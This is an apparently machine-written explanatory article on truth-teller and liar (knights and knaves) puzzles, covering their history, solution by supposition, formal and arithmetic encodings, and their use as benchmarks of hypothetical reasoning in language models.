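# Truth-teller and liar puzzles as a test of hypothetical reasoning in language models

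## What is a truth-teller and liar puzzle, and how is one solved by supposition?

A truth-teller and liar puzzle is a logic puzzle about a small group of characters, some of whom always tell the truth while the rest always lie. Each character says something, usually about the others, and the solver has to work out from these statements alone who is which. In the best-known version, the characters live on an island of knights, whose statements are all true, and knaves, whose statements are all false. The solver knows from the start that every islander is one or the other.

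In an ordinary logic exercise, the solver treats the given premises as true throughout and works out what follows from them. On the island, only the rules can be treated this way. The solver can't take an islander's remark at face value without knowing whether the islander is a knight, and the remarks are the only evidence about that. The usual method is to suppose that one of the characters is a knight, work out what would then have to be true of the others, and check for contradictions.

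This way of thinking interests people who study language models. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it answers questions by producing words in the same way. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write long ones. In *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) proposed knights and knaves puzzles as a test of suppositional reasoning, which means adopting a claim only for the sake of argument, drawing consequences from it, and using the outcome to accept, reject or qualify it. They consider this ability essential in planning and everyday reasoning, where people have to think through possibilities that may never happen.

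### Where the puzzles come from

The American logician Raymond Smullyan (1978) named the knights and knaves in *What Is the Name of This Book?*. He did not claim to have invented the form, and his chapter on the island opens with a puzzle he calls old and well known. A stranger asks an islander, A, whether he is a knight or a knave, but cannot make out the mumbled reply. The stranger then asks a second islander, B, what A said. B answers that A called himself a knave, and a third islander, C, warns the stranger that B is lying.

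This solution, like many others, uses the fact that no islander can say "I am a knave." A knight who said it would be lying, and a knave who said it would be telling the truth. B's report that A said it is therefore false, so B is a knave, and C, who called B a liar, is a knight. The stranger still can't tell whether A is a knight or a knave.

Maurice Kraitchik had told the same story in *Mathematical Recreations* (1953), with two tribes, the Arbus and the Bosnins, in place of knights and knaves. The philosopher Nelson Goodman published an even earlier version anonymously in the Boston Post in June 1931, under the title "The Truth-Tellers and the Liars", according to the bibliography at Philosophie.ch. His truth-tellers are nobles and his liars are hunters. Ahmed says either that he is a noble or that he is a hunter, but the reader isn't told which. Ali says that Ahmed called himself a hunter,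 and that Azab is a hunter. Azab says that Ahmed is a noble. Neither a noble nor a hunter can call himself a hunter, so Ali's report is false and Ali is a hunter. His claim about Azab is therefore also false, so Azab is a noble and is telling the truth when he says that Ahmed is one too. Futility Closet's *A Confusing Country* (2021), which reprints the puzzle, quotes Goodman as later calling it "by far the most popular and widely circulated of all my writings."

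Smullyan, whom Scientific American credits with raising the logic puzzle to an art, invented many variations, including islanders who lie only some of the time and islanders who are mad and believe only falsehoods. Rosenhouse (2020), in *Games for Your Mind*, a history of logic puzzles, explains that Smullyan also meant the knights and knaves to teach deep results in mathematical logic, above all Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof. Most tests of language models use only the basic island with its two kinds of people.

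### Supposing, and taking it back

A supposition is a claim that the solver temporarily treats as true to see what follows from it. The reasoning that follows from one supposition is called a branch. For example, a solver might explore one branch in which a character is a knight and another in which the same character is a knave. A branch ends in contradiction if it requires something to be both true and false. The solver discharges a supposition by dropping it and keeping only what has been shown to hold without it.

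In one puzzle from TruthQuest, Mondorf and Plank's set of test puzzles, Greeny says, "Pinky is a knave." Bluey says, "I am a knight." Pinky says, "Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave."

Suppose that Pinky is a knight. Then what Pinky says is true, so Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave. But if Greeny is a knight, what Greeny says is true as well, and Greeny says that Pinky is a knave. Pinky would have to be both, which the rules forbid. The solver discharges the supposition and keeps a single result, that Pinky is a knave. The other things that came up along the way, that Greeny is a knight and that Bluey is a knave, have to go. They followed from a supposition that turned out to be false, and for all the solver knows at this point they are false too. (As it happens, one of them is true and the other is not.)

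Greeny said that Pinky is a knave, which we now know is true, so Greeny is a knight. Unlike the earlier conclusion about Greeny, this one doesn't depend on a supposition.

That leaves Bluey, whose own remark is no help, because a knight and a knave would both claim to be a knight. The answer has to come out of Pinky's lie. Pinky said that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave, and we know that this is false. It is tempting to turn both halves around and conclude that Greeny is a knave and Bluey a knight. But an "and" statement is false as soon as either of its halves is false, so Pinky's lie leaves three possibilities open:

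- Greeny and Bluey are both knights.
- Greeny and Bluey are both knaves.
- Greeny is a knave and Bluey is a knight.

Pinky's lie is consistent with all three cases. Greeny being a knight rules out all but one, and in that case Bluey is a knight too. So Greeny and Bluey are knights and Pinky is a knave.

Joining Ali's two remarks with "and" gives Goodman's puzzle a second answer. Goodman reported that some of the versions that came back to him over the years had made this change: Ahmed said he was a hunter, and Azab is a hunter. Ali is still lying, but the part about Ahmed is enough to make the whole remark false, so nothing follows about Azab. Ahmed and Azab may both be nobles, or they may both be hunters.

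### When the first branch holds up

Pinky's case was easy because the supposition failed, but suppositions often don't. For example, three islanders called A, B and C each make a statement. A says, "If B is a knight, then C is a knave." B says, "A is a knave." C says, "A is a knight and B is a knave."

These puzzles use the logician's rule for "if–then" statements. As Rosenhouse puts it, such a statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. So if B is a knave, A's remark counts as true no matter what C is. In conversation, people expect the two parts to be related and might find a remark like that beside the point.

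Suppose that A is a knight. Then B's claim that A is a knave is false, so B is a knave. C says that A is a knight and B is a knave, which is true, so C is a knight. A's own remark is a conditional whose "if" part, that B is a knight, is false. This makes the conditional true, as a knight's statement must be. The supposition therefore leads to no contradiction, and it makes A and C knights and B a knave.

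This answer is right, but the solver has so far shown only that it is possible. The absence of a contradiction does not prove the supposition that A is a knight. To prove it, the solver must also suppose that A is a knave and check whether that leads to a contradiction.

Now suppose that A is a knave. Then B has told the truth and is a knight. A's remark must be false, which requires B and C to both be knights. But C says that A is a knight and B is a knave. Both claims are false under this supposition, so C is a knave, which contradicts the conclusion that C is a knight. A must therefore be a knight. The other two identities followed from that, so the only answer is that A is a knight, B is a knave and C is a knight.

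A small change to the puzzle shows why a solver should check both suppositions. If C instead says, "A and B are of different types," supposing that A is a knight still leads to knight, knave, knight. But supposing that A is a knave no longer leads to a contradiction. B is then a knight, A's false remark again requires C to be a knight, and C's new remark is true. Knave, knight, knight is therefore an equally good answer, which a solver who stopped after one branch would miss. If the puzzle's setter has promised exactly one answer, the solver can sensibly stop at the first that fits, but is then relying on that promise instead of proving the answer unique by refuting the other branch.

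A solver can also learn something when both suppositions are consistent. In one of Smullyan's puzzles there are again three islanders, two of whom speak. A says that B is a knave, and B says that A and C are of the same type. If A is a knight, then B is a knave and has lied, so A and C are of different types and C is a knave. Rosenhouse, who works through the puzzle, sums up this step by saying that *if* A is a knight, then C is a knave. This discharges the supposition, since the conditional holds whatever A turns out to be. If A is a knave, then B is a knight and has told the truth, so C is of the same type as A and is again a knave. C is a knave in both cases, so the solver can assert this without supposing anything about A. The two remarks do not determine which of A and B is the knight.

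The amount of work depends on where the solver begins. In the puzzle with the "if", starting with A works well because B's direct accusation settles B's identity whether the solver assumes A is a knight or a knave. Starting with C takes more work. If C is a knave, C's "and" statement is false, which leaves three possibilities for A and B that the solver has to eliminate one by one. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people and language models explain a solution, they tend to give each character a provisional identity in turn and go back to change one when they reach a contradiction. They rarely list and test every combination of knights and knaves, though a computer can do so easily.

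### Writing the puzzle as a formula

For a computer, someone first has to put the puzzle into symbols. The standard method is the biconditional encoding, which turns each utterance into a claim of the form "the speaker is a knight if and only if the statement is true." For the puzzle with Greeny, Bluey and Pinky, let G stand for "Greeny is a knight", B for "Bluey is a knight" and P for "Pinky is a knight". Write ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and ⇔ for "if and only if". The whole puzzle is then

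(G ⇔ ¬P) ∧ (B ⇔ B) ∧ (P ⇔ (G ∧ ¬B))

A statement with ⇔ is true when its two sides are both true or both false. So G ⇔ ¬P means that if Greeny is a knight, Pinky is a knave, and if Greeny is a knave, Pinky is a knight. Some researchers write these cases as separate rules. *A Puzzle-Based Dataset for Natural Language Inference* (2021), which draws on 300 knights-and-knaves puzzles, has one rule that makes a knight's message true and another that makes a knave's message false.

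The formula links each speaker's identity to the truth of their statement without assuming that any statement is true. These links are certain before the solver knows who is lying. A solution is any way of making the letters true or false that makes the whole formula true. Suppose G and B are true and P is false. Both sides of the first bracket are then true. In the last bracket, P is false, and so is "G and not B", because Bluey is a knight, so the two sides match. If all three are knights, the first bracket fails because G is true and ¬P is false.

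The middle bracket, B ⇔ B, is true whether or not Bluey is a knight, which is why a solver learns nothing from "I am a knight." Mondorf and Plank's formula for this puzzle has a bare B in the middle instead, which assumes that Bluey is a knight. This doesn't affect the answer here, since Bluey is a knight anyway, but the same mistake can make other puzzles unsolvable. In one puzzle from their prompts, A says that C is a liar and B is a truth-teller, B says "I am a truth-teller", and C says that A is a truth-teller. The only solution is that all three are liars, so assuming that B is a truth-teller would leave no solution. Since Mondorf and Plank keep only puzzles with exactly one solution, the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the puzzles.

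"I am a knave" has the opposite problem. For a speaker K it becomes K ⇔ ¬K, which is false whether K is a knight or a knave, so a puzzle containing it has no solution. Xie and colleagues' puzzle generator discards such statements and draws new ones. A longer statement can be equivalent to this one. Smullyan has an islander say, "Either I am a knave or else two plus two equals five." Because the second part is false, the remark is true only when the speaker is a knave, so no islander could make it. Smullyan concludes that the problem's author has said something false. A knave can, however, say "I am a knave" as part of a longer "and" statement if another part is false. For example, a knave can say "I am a knave, but B isn't" if B is also a knave. A knight can't say it, so the solver learns that both are knaves.

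### Why testers like them

A program can write puzzles of this kind because they reduce to formulas. The generator built by Xie and colleagues takes the number of characters and a limit on how complicated each statement may be, then randomly assembles statements from "X is telling the truth", "X is lying" and the connectives "not", "and", "or", "if–then" and "if and only if". A second program tries every combination of knights and knaves and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination works. For eight characters, even with fairly simple statements, they estimate that there are about 10^24 different puzzles. In a random sample of 100,000, about 30 percent had a single solution. The number of puzzles is practically unlimited except at the smallest sizes. There are so few with two characters that they included only 200 in their training set, compared with 1,000 for each larger size.

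The resulting puzzles can sound stilted. In an example from *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver replies, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave. Both parts of his reply would then be false, which would make the "if and only if" statement true, but a knave cannot say anything true. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

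Automatic generation lets a tester set puzzles that a model is very unlikely to have encountered before. It also makes perturbations easy to produce. A perturbation is a small change to a puzzle's logic or wording, made to test whether a model still solves it. Replacing one character's statement can change who is lying, and the program works out the new answer. Changing the wording is even easier. For example, some puzzles in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) have heroes and villains instead of knights and knaves, with the same rules.

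Answers are just as easy to mark. Each character is either a truth-teller or a liar, so, as *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) points out, a logic program can check the constraints directly, without anyone judging the answer's quality. The usual measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of puzzles in which the model identifies every character correctly. A model that gets five of six characters right scores zero for that puzzle.

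Testers can also make the puzzles harder by adding characters. Each extra character doubles the number of combinations, from 4 with two characters to 256 with eight, and Xie and colleagues found that the models they tested became less accurate as characters were added. For someone who reasons by supposition, difficulty grows somewhat more slowly than the number of combinations, because one supposition can settle several characters at once, as supposing A a knight did above. Longer and more complicated statements also make the puzzles harder, so the generator has a separate setting for them.

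Finally, random guessing works poorly except on the smallest puzzles. If a puzzle has n characters and one correct answer, someone who tosses a coin for each character has a 1 in 2^n chance of getting them all right, which is 1 in 4 for two characters, 1 in 8 for three, 1 in 64 for six and 1 in 256 for eight. These odds assume that the guesser ignores what the characters say. Greeny calls Pinky a knave, so the two must be of opposite types, and noticing only that cuts the eight possible combinations to four. A score slightly above the coin-tossing rate may therefore reflect no more than one or two such observations.

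## How does this differ from deduction from premises taken as given?

In most tests of logical reasoning, the solver can take every sentence in the question as true. Mondorf and Plank contrast their puzzles with such tests, including RuleTaker, FOLIO and EntailmentBank, in which the model only has to derive what follows. In their puzzles, the model must also work out which statements are true. The researchers knew of no earlier deduction test that required models to do both.

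RuleTaker consists of short invented facts and rules. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares 33 reasoning datasets and quotes "Bob is round" and "If someone is young and round then they are kind" as typical of RuleTaker. If Bob is also young, a model should conclude that he is kind. In EntailmentBank, a model arranges statements about science into a tree that leads to a conclusion.

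Taking premises as given means accepting all of them, however doubtful, and using nothing else. People wrote FOLIO's sentences by hand, and some are odd. One item has these premises: all eels are fish, no fish are plants, everything is a plant or an animal, nothing that breathes is paper, all animals breathe, and if a sea eel is an eel or a plant, then it is an eel or an animal. It doesn't follow that a sea eel is an eel, because all the premises would still hold if sea eels were a kind of worm. Most readers know that a sea eel is an eel, but they have to leave that knowledge out.

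### The same sentences, first as premises and then as remarks

As premises, the sentences "Ben is a knave" and "If Ben is a knave, then Cal is a knave" imply in one step that Cal is a knave.

Now suppose that two islanders say these things. Ann says, "Ben is a knave." Cal, referring to himself by name, says, "If Ben is a knave, then Cal is a knave." The one-step argument no longer works, because the solver doesn't know whether either remark is true.

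Suppose that Cal is a knave. His "if–then" remark must then be false, so its "then" part, that Cal is a knave, is false too. This contradicts the supposition, so Cal is a knight and his remark is true. If Ben were a knave, the remark would imply that Cal is a knave too, which he isn't. Ben is therefore a knight, and Ann, who called him a knave, is a knave.

So Ben and Cal are knaves if the two sentences are premises, but knights if the same sentences are remarks. A solver who mistook the remarks for facts would get a definite answer that is wrong about both men. In the puzzle with Greeny, Bluey and Pinky, the same mistake would lead to no answer, because Bluey calls himself a knight and Pinky calls him a knave, and both can't be true.

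### The same kind of validity

The contrast is real, but it is easy to overstate. The solver on the island does have premises. It is a fact that Ann said Ben is a knave, and the rules about knights and knaves are facts too. The biconditional encoding combines the two. Writing A, B and C for "Ann is a knight", "Ben is a knight" and "Cal is a knight", and → for "if–then", the puzzle becomes

(A ⇔ ¬B) ∧ (C ⇔ (¬B → ¬C))

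This formula is true only when A is false and B and C are true. The answer therefore follows from the formula in the same sense that "Bob is kind" follows from the facts and rules about Bob. In both cases, the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false.

Premises can also be turned into suppositions. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a set of 400 proof-writing problems, half of which have no premises. They made these by folding the premises of ordinary problems into the goal, so that a model has to prove a single statement of the form "if all of these things hold, then so does this." The natural way to prove it is to suppose the old premises, derive the old goal and then discharge the supposition. The old goal still follows from the old premises, as it did before. A given premise is much like a supposition that the test's author makes for the solver and never discharges.

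RuleTaker gives the solver plain facts to start from, such as that Bob is round, and applying a rule to them produces another plain fact. An encoded puzzle gives only links between facts. From A ⇔ ¬B, the solver learns that Ann and Ben are of opposite types but not which is which, so it usually starts with a supposition.

### How natural deduction handles suppositions

Logicians worked out how to do this safely in the 1920s and 1930s. *Gentzen and Jaśkowski Natural Deduction* (Hazen and Pelletier, 2014) traces the idea to a seminar that Jan Łukasiewicz gave in 1926. The logical systems of the time derived every theorem from axioms. Łukasiewicz observed that mathematicians instead make "arbitrary assumptions" and see where they lead, and he wondered whether a logical theory could do the same and still yield the same theorems. Stanisław Jaśkowski presented such a system in 1927 and published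 his work in 1934, the same year that Gerhard Gentzen independently published another. Such systems are now called natural deduction.

In one version of his method, Jaśkowski drew a box around the part of a proof that depended on a supposition and wrote the supposition on the box's first line. A box can contain other boxes. Once a box is closed, nothing inside it can justify a line outside. Gentzen wrote proofs as trees with the suppositions at the tips. He numbered each supposition and crossed out the number when he discharged it.

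Three rules allow a solver to close a box and keep something:

- **Conditional proof.** If supposing A leads to X, the solver may assert "if A, then X".
- **Proof by contradiction.** If supposing A leads to both X and "not X", the solver may assert "not A".
- **Proof by cases.** If the solver already has "A or B", and X follows from supposing A and also from supposing B, the solver may assert X.

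Every islander is a knight or a knave, so a solver can always use proof by cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) describes a system for ordinary "and", "or" and "not" logic whose only rule for suppositions lets a solver assert whatever follows both from a claim and from its negation. A solver applies that rule by supposing first that an islander is a knight and then that the same islander is a knave, and keeping whatever follows in both cases.

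Here is the refutation of the supposition that Pinky is a knight, with a vertical line in place of the box. G, B and P again stand for "Greeny is a knight", "Bluey is a knight" and "Pinky is a knight".

```
1   G ⇔ ¬P            given, from Greeny's remark
2   P ⇔ (G ∧ ¬B)      given, from Pinky's remark
3   │  P              supposition
4   │  G ∧ ¬B         from 2 and 3
5   │  G              from 4
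6   │  ¬P             from 1 and 5; contradicts 3
7   ¬P                from 3–6, by contradiction; 3 discharged
8   G                 from 1 and 7
```

Lines 1 and 2 hold both inside and outside the box. On line 4, the solver treats what Pinky said as true, but only because they supposed on line 3 that Pinky is a knight. The letter G appears twice, and after line 7 the solver may use only its second appearance, on line 8.

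Hazen and Pelletier note that teachers often explain discharging a supposition as the end of a pretence, in which the solver has been writing as if the supposition were true. They doubt that pretending has much to do with deduction. On their account, a person who draws a conclusion from premises they believe can think about the subject alone, for instance about Ben and Cal. A person who argues by cases must also think about arguments, because they have to notice that the conclusion follows from each alternative. They learn this "by inspection of deductions from hypotheses you don't believe." If this is right, reasoning from suppositions takes something extra, even though the standard of validity is the same. But the account concerns how reasoning seems to people, and showing that anything similar happens in a language model would take separate evidence.

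Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that many datasets are made by chaining simple rules, each of which derives one sentence from others. Such a chain cannot mark which lines depend on a supposition, so it cannot properly represent a proof that uses one. ProntoQA, for instance, requires only the rule that derives "X" from "A" and "if A, then X". The contrast with the puzzles looks so sharp partly because tests of this kind differ from them in two ways, in that all their statements are true and solving them takes no suppositions.

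### Unknown truth without suppositions, and suppositions without unknown truth

These two differences can occur separately. A task can include statements that may be false without requiring the solver to suppose anything, and it can require a supposition even when every statement is true.

| | No supposition needed | Supposition needed by the usual method |
|---|---|---|
| **All statements given as true** | Bob is young and round. Anyone young and round is kind. Is Bob kind? | Alex is a dax or a fep. Every dax is a wug. Every fep is a wug. Is Alex a wug? |
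| **Some statements may be false** | Dana lies. Eli says Dana tells the truth. Does Eli tell the truth? | Greeny, Bluey and Pinky each make a remark. Who is a knight? |

The question about Dana and Eli is a short version of Web of Lies, a task in BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 collection of 23 tasks for language models. As *LiveBench* (2024) describes the task, the first sentence states whether one person lies or tells the truth, and each later sentence reports what someone says about the previous person. The example could continue with Fay, who says that Eli lies. Dana lies, so Eli's claim that Dana tells the truth is false and Eli lies. That makes Fay's claim true, so Fay tells the truth. The solver judges whether each statement is true but never has to suppose anything, because the puzzle states whether the first person lies, and this determines whether each later person does.

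A solver can answer every question even more easily by counting how many times "lies" occurs in the statements. Each "lies" in the chain reverses the answer and each "tells the truth" leaves it unchanged, so the last person is honest exactly when the count is even, as it is here.

According to *LiveBench*, models were already scoring near 100 percent on the task by October 2022. That result is not evidence that they could reason from suppositions. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the leading models scored above 90 percent on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole by early 2025. They replaced all 23 of its tasks with harder ones.

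Web of Lies has also become harder in other ways. In the *LiveBench* version, each question covers three people instead of one, and the puzzle includes misleading clues, such as a remark about someone whose own chain leads nowhere. Some people are identified only by their location, so a clue might be that the person at the museum says the person at the ice rink lies. The solver has to search more and keep track of more, but none of these changes by itself requires a supposition.

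*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on the BIG-Bench Extra Hard version that supports the same conclusion. A trained program wrote and revised the instructions for a model. When the instructions only defined truth-tellers and liars, the model scored 52 percent and tended to reason in circles. Adding symbols for "same type" and "opposite type" raised the score to 67 percent. The program's later instructions were to find one thing that is certainly true and deduce everything else from it, which is the method that solves the original chain.

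In the question about Alex, by contrast, every statement is taken as true, but the solver doesn't know whether Alex is a dax or a fep and so has to try both. Saparov and colleagues included problems of this form in PrOntoQA-OOD, a 2023 test set that extends PrOntoQA to six rules of deduction, including proof by cases and proof by contradiction. The problems use invented nouns so that a model can't rely on what it knows about the world. In the reference solution to a proof by cases, one paragraph begins by assuming the first alternative and the next by assuming the second. *JustLogic*, a 2025 test with given premises, also includes both kinds of proof among its seven argument forms.

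Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, tested 23 open models on problems from PrOntoQA-OOD. All had fewer than ten billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Every model scored above 95 percent on the simplest rules, such as joining two facts with "and". On proof by cases, a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters scored zero, and an OpenELM model with 1.1 billion scored 53 percent. On proof by contradiction, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored zero, and a Stable LM model with 1.6 billion scored 22 percent.

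Hsiao and Dutta interpret the jumps as size thresholds, but their results fit this only loosely. An OpenELM model with 270 million parameters scored 41 percent on proof by cases. The GPT-2 models' prompts also contained three worked examples instead of the eight used for the other models, because GPT-2 can't process longer prompts. And proofs by cases and by contradiction are longer than the others, so a low score might reflect trouble with length as much as with suppositions.

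Larger and newer models have since made rapid progress. For their 400 problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou described a small language for natural deduction in the prompt and had a program check each proof line by line, allowing minor slips such as a missing bracket. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote acceptable proofs for 15 percent of the problems, GPT-5 for 92 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 99 percent. Under strict checking, the two best models still scored 93 and 92 percent. The problems are fairly easy, most with no more than three letters, but half of them have no premises. On such problems, the best models of early 2026 could open and close suppositions reliably.

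One of GPT-5's failures shows how a supposition can go wrong when all the premises are given. The goal was to prove that A and C are both true. The premises include "if B, then A" and "either C is false or A is true", and they also imply that if B and C are both true or both false, then C is true. A can be proved by supposing that it is false. Then B and C are both false, which implies that C is true, a contradiction. GPT-5 instead argued by cases from "either C is false or A is true". In the case where C is false, it asserted A without deriving anything to support it, and the program rejected the proof.

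### Supposing what may be true and supposing what is false

Someone reasoning counterfactually also starts from a supposition, but asks what would follow if a known fact were different. A solver who supposes that Pinky is a knight doesn't yet know whether this is true, and rejects it if it conflicts with something established. A counterfactual reasoner already knows that the supposition is false, so a conflict with the facts is no reason to reject it. The reasoner has to decide which other facts to give up along with the one it contradicts.

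After working out that Greeny is a knight and Pinky a knave, the solver can ask what would have happened if Pinky had been a knight. Greeny, being honest, would not have called Pinky a knave. This answer is coherent because it keeps Greeny's honesty fixed and changes the remark. While solving the puzzle, however, the solver keeps the remarks fixed and leaves everyone's honesty open, so supposing that Pinky is a knight leads to a contradiction.

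Premises that people disbelieve also pose a separate difficulty. Schroyens, Fleerackers and Maes (2010), in *General aptitude and the assumption of truth in deductively rational reasoning*, describe a study by Markovits in which children reasoned from false statements, such as that a window will break if someone throws a feather at it. The children more readily accepted valid conclusions when the statement was part of a fantasy.

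In their first experiment, Schroyens and colleagues analysed answers from 100 Flemish secondary-school students, who rated the certainty of conclusions drawn from everyday rules, such as that lying in the sun for a long time burns the skin. For valid arguments, average certainty fell from 0.83 to 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the rule had many familiar exceptions. Anyone who took the rule as true would have had no reason to think of exceptions. For invalid arguments, where taking the rule as true does not exclude the counterexamples, certainty fell further, from 0.81 to 0.49. Schroyens and colleagues conclude that some people hold back knowledge that conflicts with a premise, while others give up the premise. A solver who supposes that Pinky is a knight has no such knowledge to hold back, because nobody has prior beliefs about Pinky.

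## Can the puzzles be solved without supposing anything?

Solvers usually start a truth-teller and liar puzzle with a supposition, but they can also list every combination of knights and knaves, encode the puzzle as a formula and calculate with it, or hand the puzzle to another program. Some puzzles also contain a remark that reveals whether its speaker is a knight or a knave. Testers usually mark only the final answer, so a correct answer reached in any of these ways earns the same score as one reached by reasoning from suppositions.

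### Listing every combination

A truth table has one row for each combination of knights and knaves, which makes eight for the puzzle with Greeny, Bluey and Pinky. Greeny says that Pinky is a knave, and Pinky says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave. In each row, the solver works out whether these remarks would be true and keeps the row only if the knights' remarks are true and the knaves' are false. Bluey's "I am a knight" fits every row, so the table doesn't include it.

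| Greeny | Bluey | Pinky | Greeny's remark | Pinky's remark | Whose remark doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | knight | false | false | Greeny's and Pinky's |
| knight | knight | knave | true | false | nobody's |
| knight | knave | knight | false | true | Greeny's |
| knight | knave | knave | true | true | Pinky's |
| knave | knight | knight | false | false | Pinky's |
| knave | knight | knave | true | false | Greeny's |
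| knave | knave | knight | false | false | Pinky's |
| knave | knave | knave | true | false | Greeny's |

In *A Note on Knights, Knaves, and Truth Tables*, a school project by a student and a teacher, Reinhart and Boyd call the puzzles "ideally suited" to this treatment.

Each row is arguably itself a supposition. CHAMP's *Knights and Knaves*, a set of worked solutions, calls the rows "cases". *t1* (Mäsak, 2013), a review of entries to a programming contest, describes the method as supposing first that each islander is a knight and then that he is a knave.

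The reply is that each row already specifies everyone's identity, so the solver only has to check whether the truth or falsity of each remark fits its speaker. Someone who supposes only that Pinky is a knight has to infer what Greeny and Bluey must then be, but refuting that supposition eliminates four rows instead of one. Using the table therefore involves supposing only in a weak sense. The solver considers a combination without asserting it, but follows no chain of consequences and has no intermediate results to withdraw.

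Xie and colleagues wrote a separate program for each method. Their "Solver" checks every complete combination, because it has to count the solutions. Only their "Reasoner", which writes out model solutions, works from suppositions. It assigns provisional identities and goes back when it reaches a contradiction, as people tend to do.

### Calculating with the formula

*Solving Knights-and-Knaves with one equation* (Ciraulo and Maschio, 2020) turns the puzzles into arithmetic. 1 stands for "true" or a knight, and 0 for "false" or a knave. If A says P, then a = p, which is the biconditional encoding in another notation. The arithmetic is modulo 2, so all that matters is whether a number is odd or even. This means 1 + 1 = 0, and any letter added to itself gives 0. "Not p" becomes p + 1, "p and q" becomes pq, "if p, then q" becomes pq + p + 1, and "p if and only if q" becomes p + q + 1.

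For Greeny and Pinky this gives

```
g = p + 1
p = g(b + 1)
```

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = (p + 1)(b + 1), which expands to p = pb + p + b + 1. Cancelling p and rearranging gives b(p + 1) = 1. A product is 1 only if both factors are 1, so b = 1 and p = 0, and the first equation then gives g = 1. Greeny and Bluey are knights and Pinky is a knave.

The same method works on the earlier puzzle in which A says, "If B is a knight, then C is a knave," B calls A a knave, and C says that A is a knight and B a knave. Solving that one by supposition took two branches. The equations are

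```
a = bc + 1
b = a + 1
c = a(b + 1)
```

The second equation gives b + 1 = a, so the third becomes c = a·a = a. The first then becomes a = (a + 1)a + 1 = a + a + 1 = 1. So A and C are knights and B is a knave, and there is no second branch to check.

Every line of these calculations follows from the encoded formula without any supposition, so the solver has none to discharge. The step from a·a to a does depend on two cases, 0·0 = 0 and 1·1 = 1, but whoever justified the rule already checked them, and a solver who uses it needn't check them again.

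O'Reilly's *Algorithmic Problem Solving*, a textbook, calls working through the cases "clumsy" and recommends calculation instead. Coursework solutions from the University of Nottingham contain a short example. One islander, A, makes a statement S, so A = S. Someone then asks a second islander, B, whether S is true. B answers "yes" exactly when B = S, and therefore exactly when B = A, so "yes" means that the two islanders are of the same type, whatever S is.

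Calculation isn't always this simple. The equation ab = 0 means only that at least one of A and B is a knave, and unless another equation narrows the possibilities, the solver must go back to trying alternatives. Ciraulo and Maschio also show how to combine a whole puzzle into a single equation, but admit that this is "seldom convenient".

### When adding the equations is enough

Most of the difficulty comes from multiplying letters, and some puzzles don't require it. A remark that calls someone a knight or a knave, or that says whether two characters are the same type, becomes a linear equation, in which letters are added but never multiplied. Three of the five kinds of statement in Mondorf and Plank's TruthQuest are linear: claims about oneself, claims about one other character, and "if and only if" statements. The other two kinds, "and" statements and "if–then" statements, are not linear.

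Here is a linear puzzle. A says, "B is a knight if and only if C is a knight." B says, "A is a knave." C says, "B is a knave."

```
a = b + c + 1
b = a + 1
c = b + 1
```

Adding the three equations gives a + b + c on the left. On the right, the two b's cancel and the three 1's reduce to a single 1, leaving a + c + 1. So b = 1, which means B is a knight. B's remark is therefore true, so A is a knave. C called B a knave, so C is a knave too.

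A solver can use the same trick on puzzles that determine only some of the characters' types. In one of Smullyan's puzzles, A calls B a knave and B says that A and C are the same type. Adding a = b + 1 to b = a + c + 1 gives c = 0, so the solver finds that C is a knave without trying A as a knight and then as a knave. *What is the Title of this Paper?* (2023), which describes an algorithm for knights and knaves puzzles, uses this one as an example of a partly determined puzzle.

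The contest that Mäsak reviewed allowed only linear statements about one or two islanders. Many entrants still tried every combination, of which there are 1,024 for ten islanders. One entrant used Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for combining linear equations to isolate each unknown. Its work grows with the cube of the number of islanders, whereas the number of combinations doubles with each added islander.

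The simplest linear puzzles, in which every remark calls some other character a knight or a knave, never have exactly one solution. If S calls X a knight, S and X must be of the same type, and if S calls X a knave, they must be of different types. If every knight in a solution becomes a knave and every knave becomes a knight, characters who matched still match and those who differed still differ, so the result is also a solution. Solutions therefore come in pairs, and a puzzle has either none or an even number of them.

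A puzzle with a single answer needs a statement that breaks this symmetry. In the linear example above, A's remark breaks it by linking three characters, because a + b + c = 1 becomes a + b + c = 0 when all three change. In Web of Lies, the symmetry is broken by the opening statement that a particular person lies or tells the truth. Xie and colleagues, like Mondorf and Plank, keep only puzzles with one solution, so none of their puzzles can consist entirely of statements in which characters call one another knights or knaves.

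### Remarks that give the speaker away

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gives an example of an "easy" puzzle with five characters. One of them, Eurydice, says, "Victoria is a knight and Victoria is a knave." Nobody can be both, so Eurydice is a knave. Victoria says that Eurydice is not a knave, so Victoria is a knave too.

Quillan calls Henry a knave, so exactly one of the two is a knight. Henry says that he or Quillan is a knight. That is true, so Henry is a knight and Quillan is a knave. Thorsten says that Eurydice is a knight or Quillan is a knave, which is also true, so Thorsten is a knight. The solver has identified all five without supposing anything.

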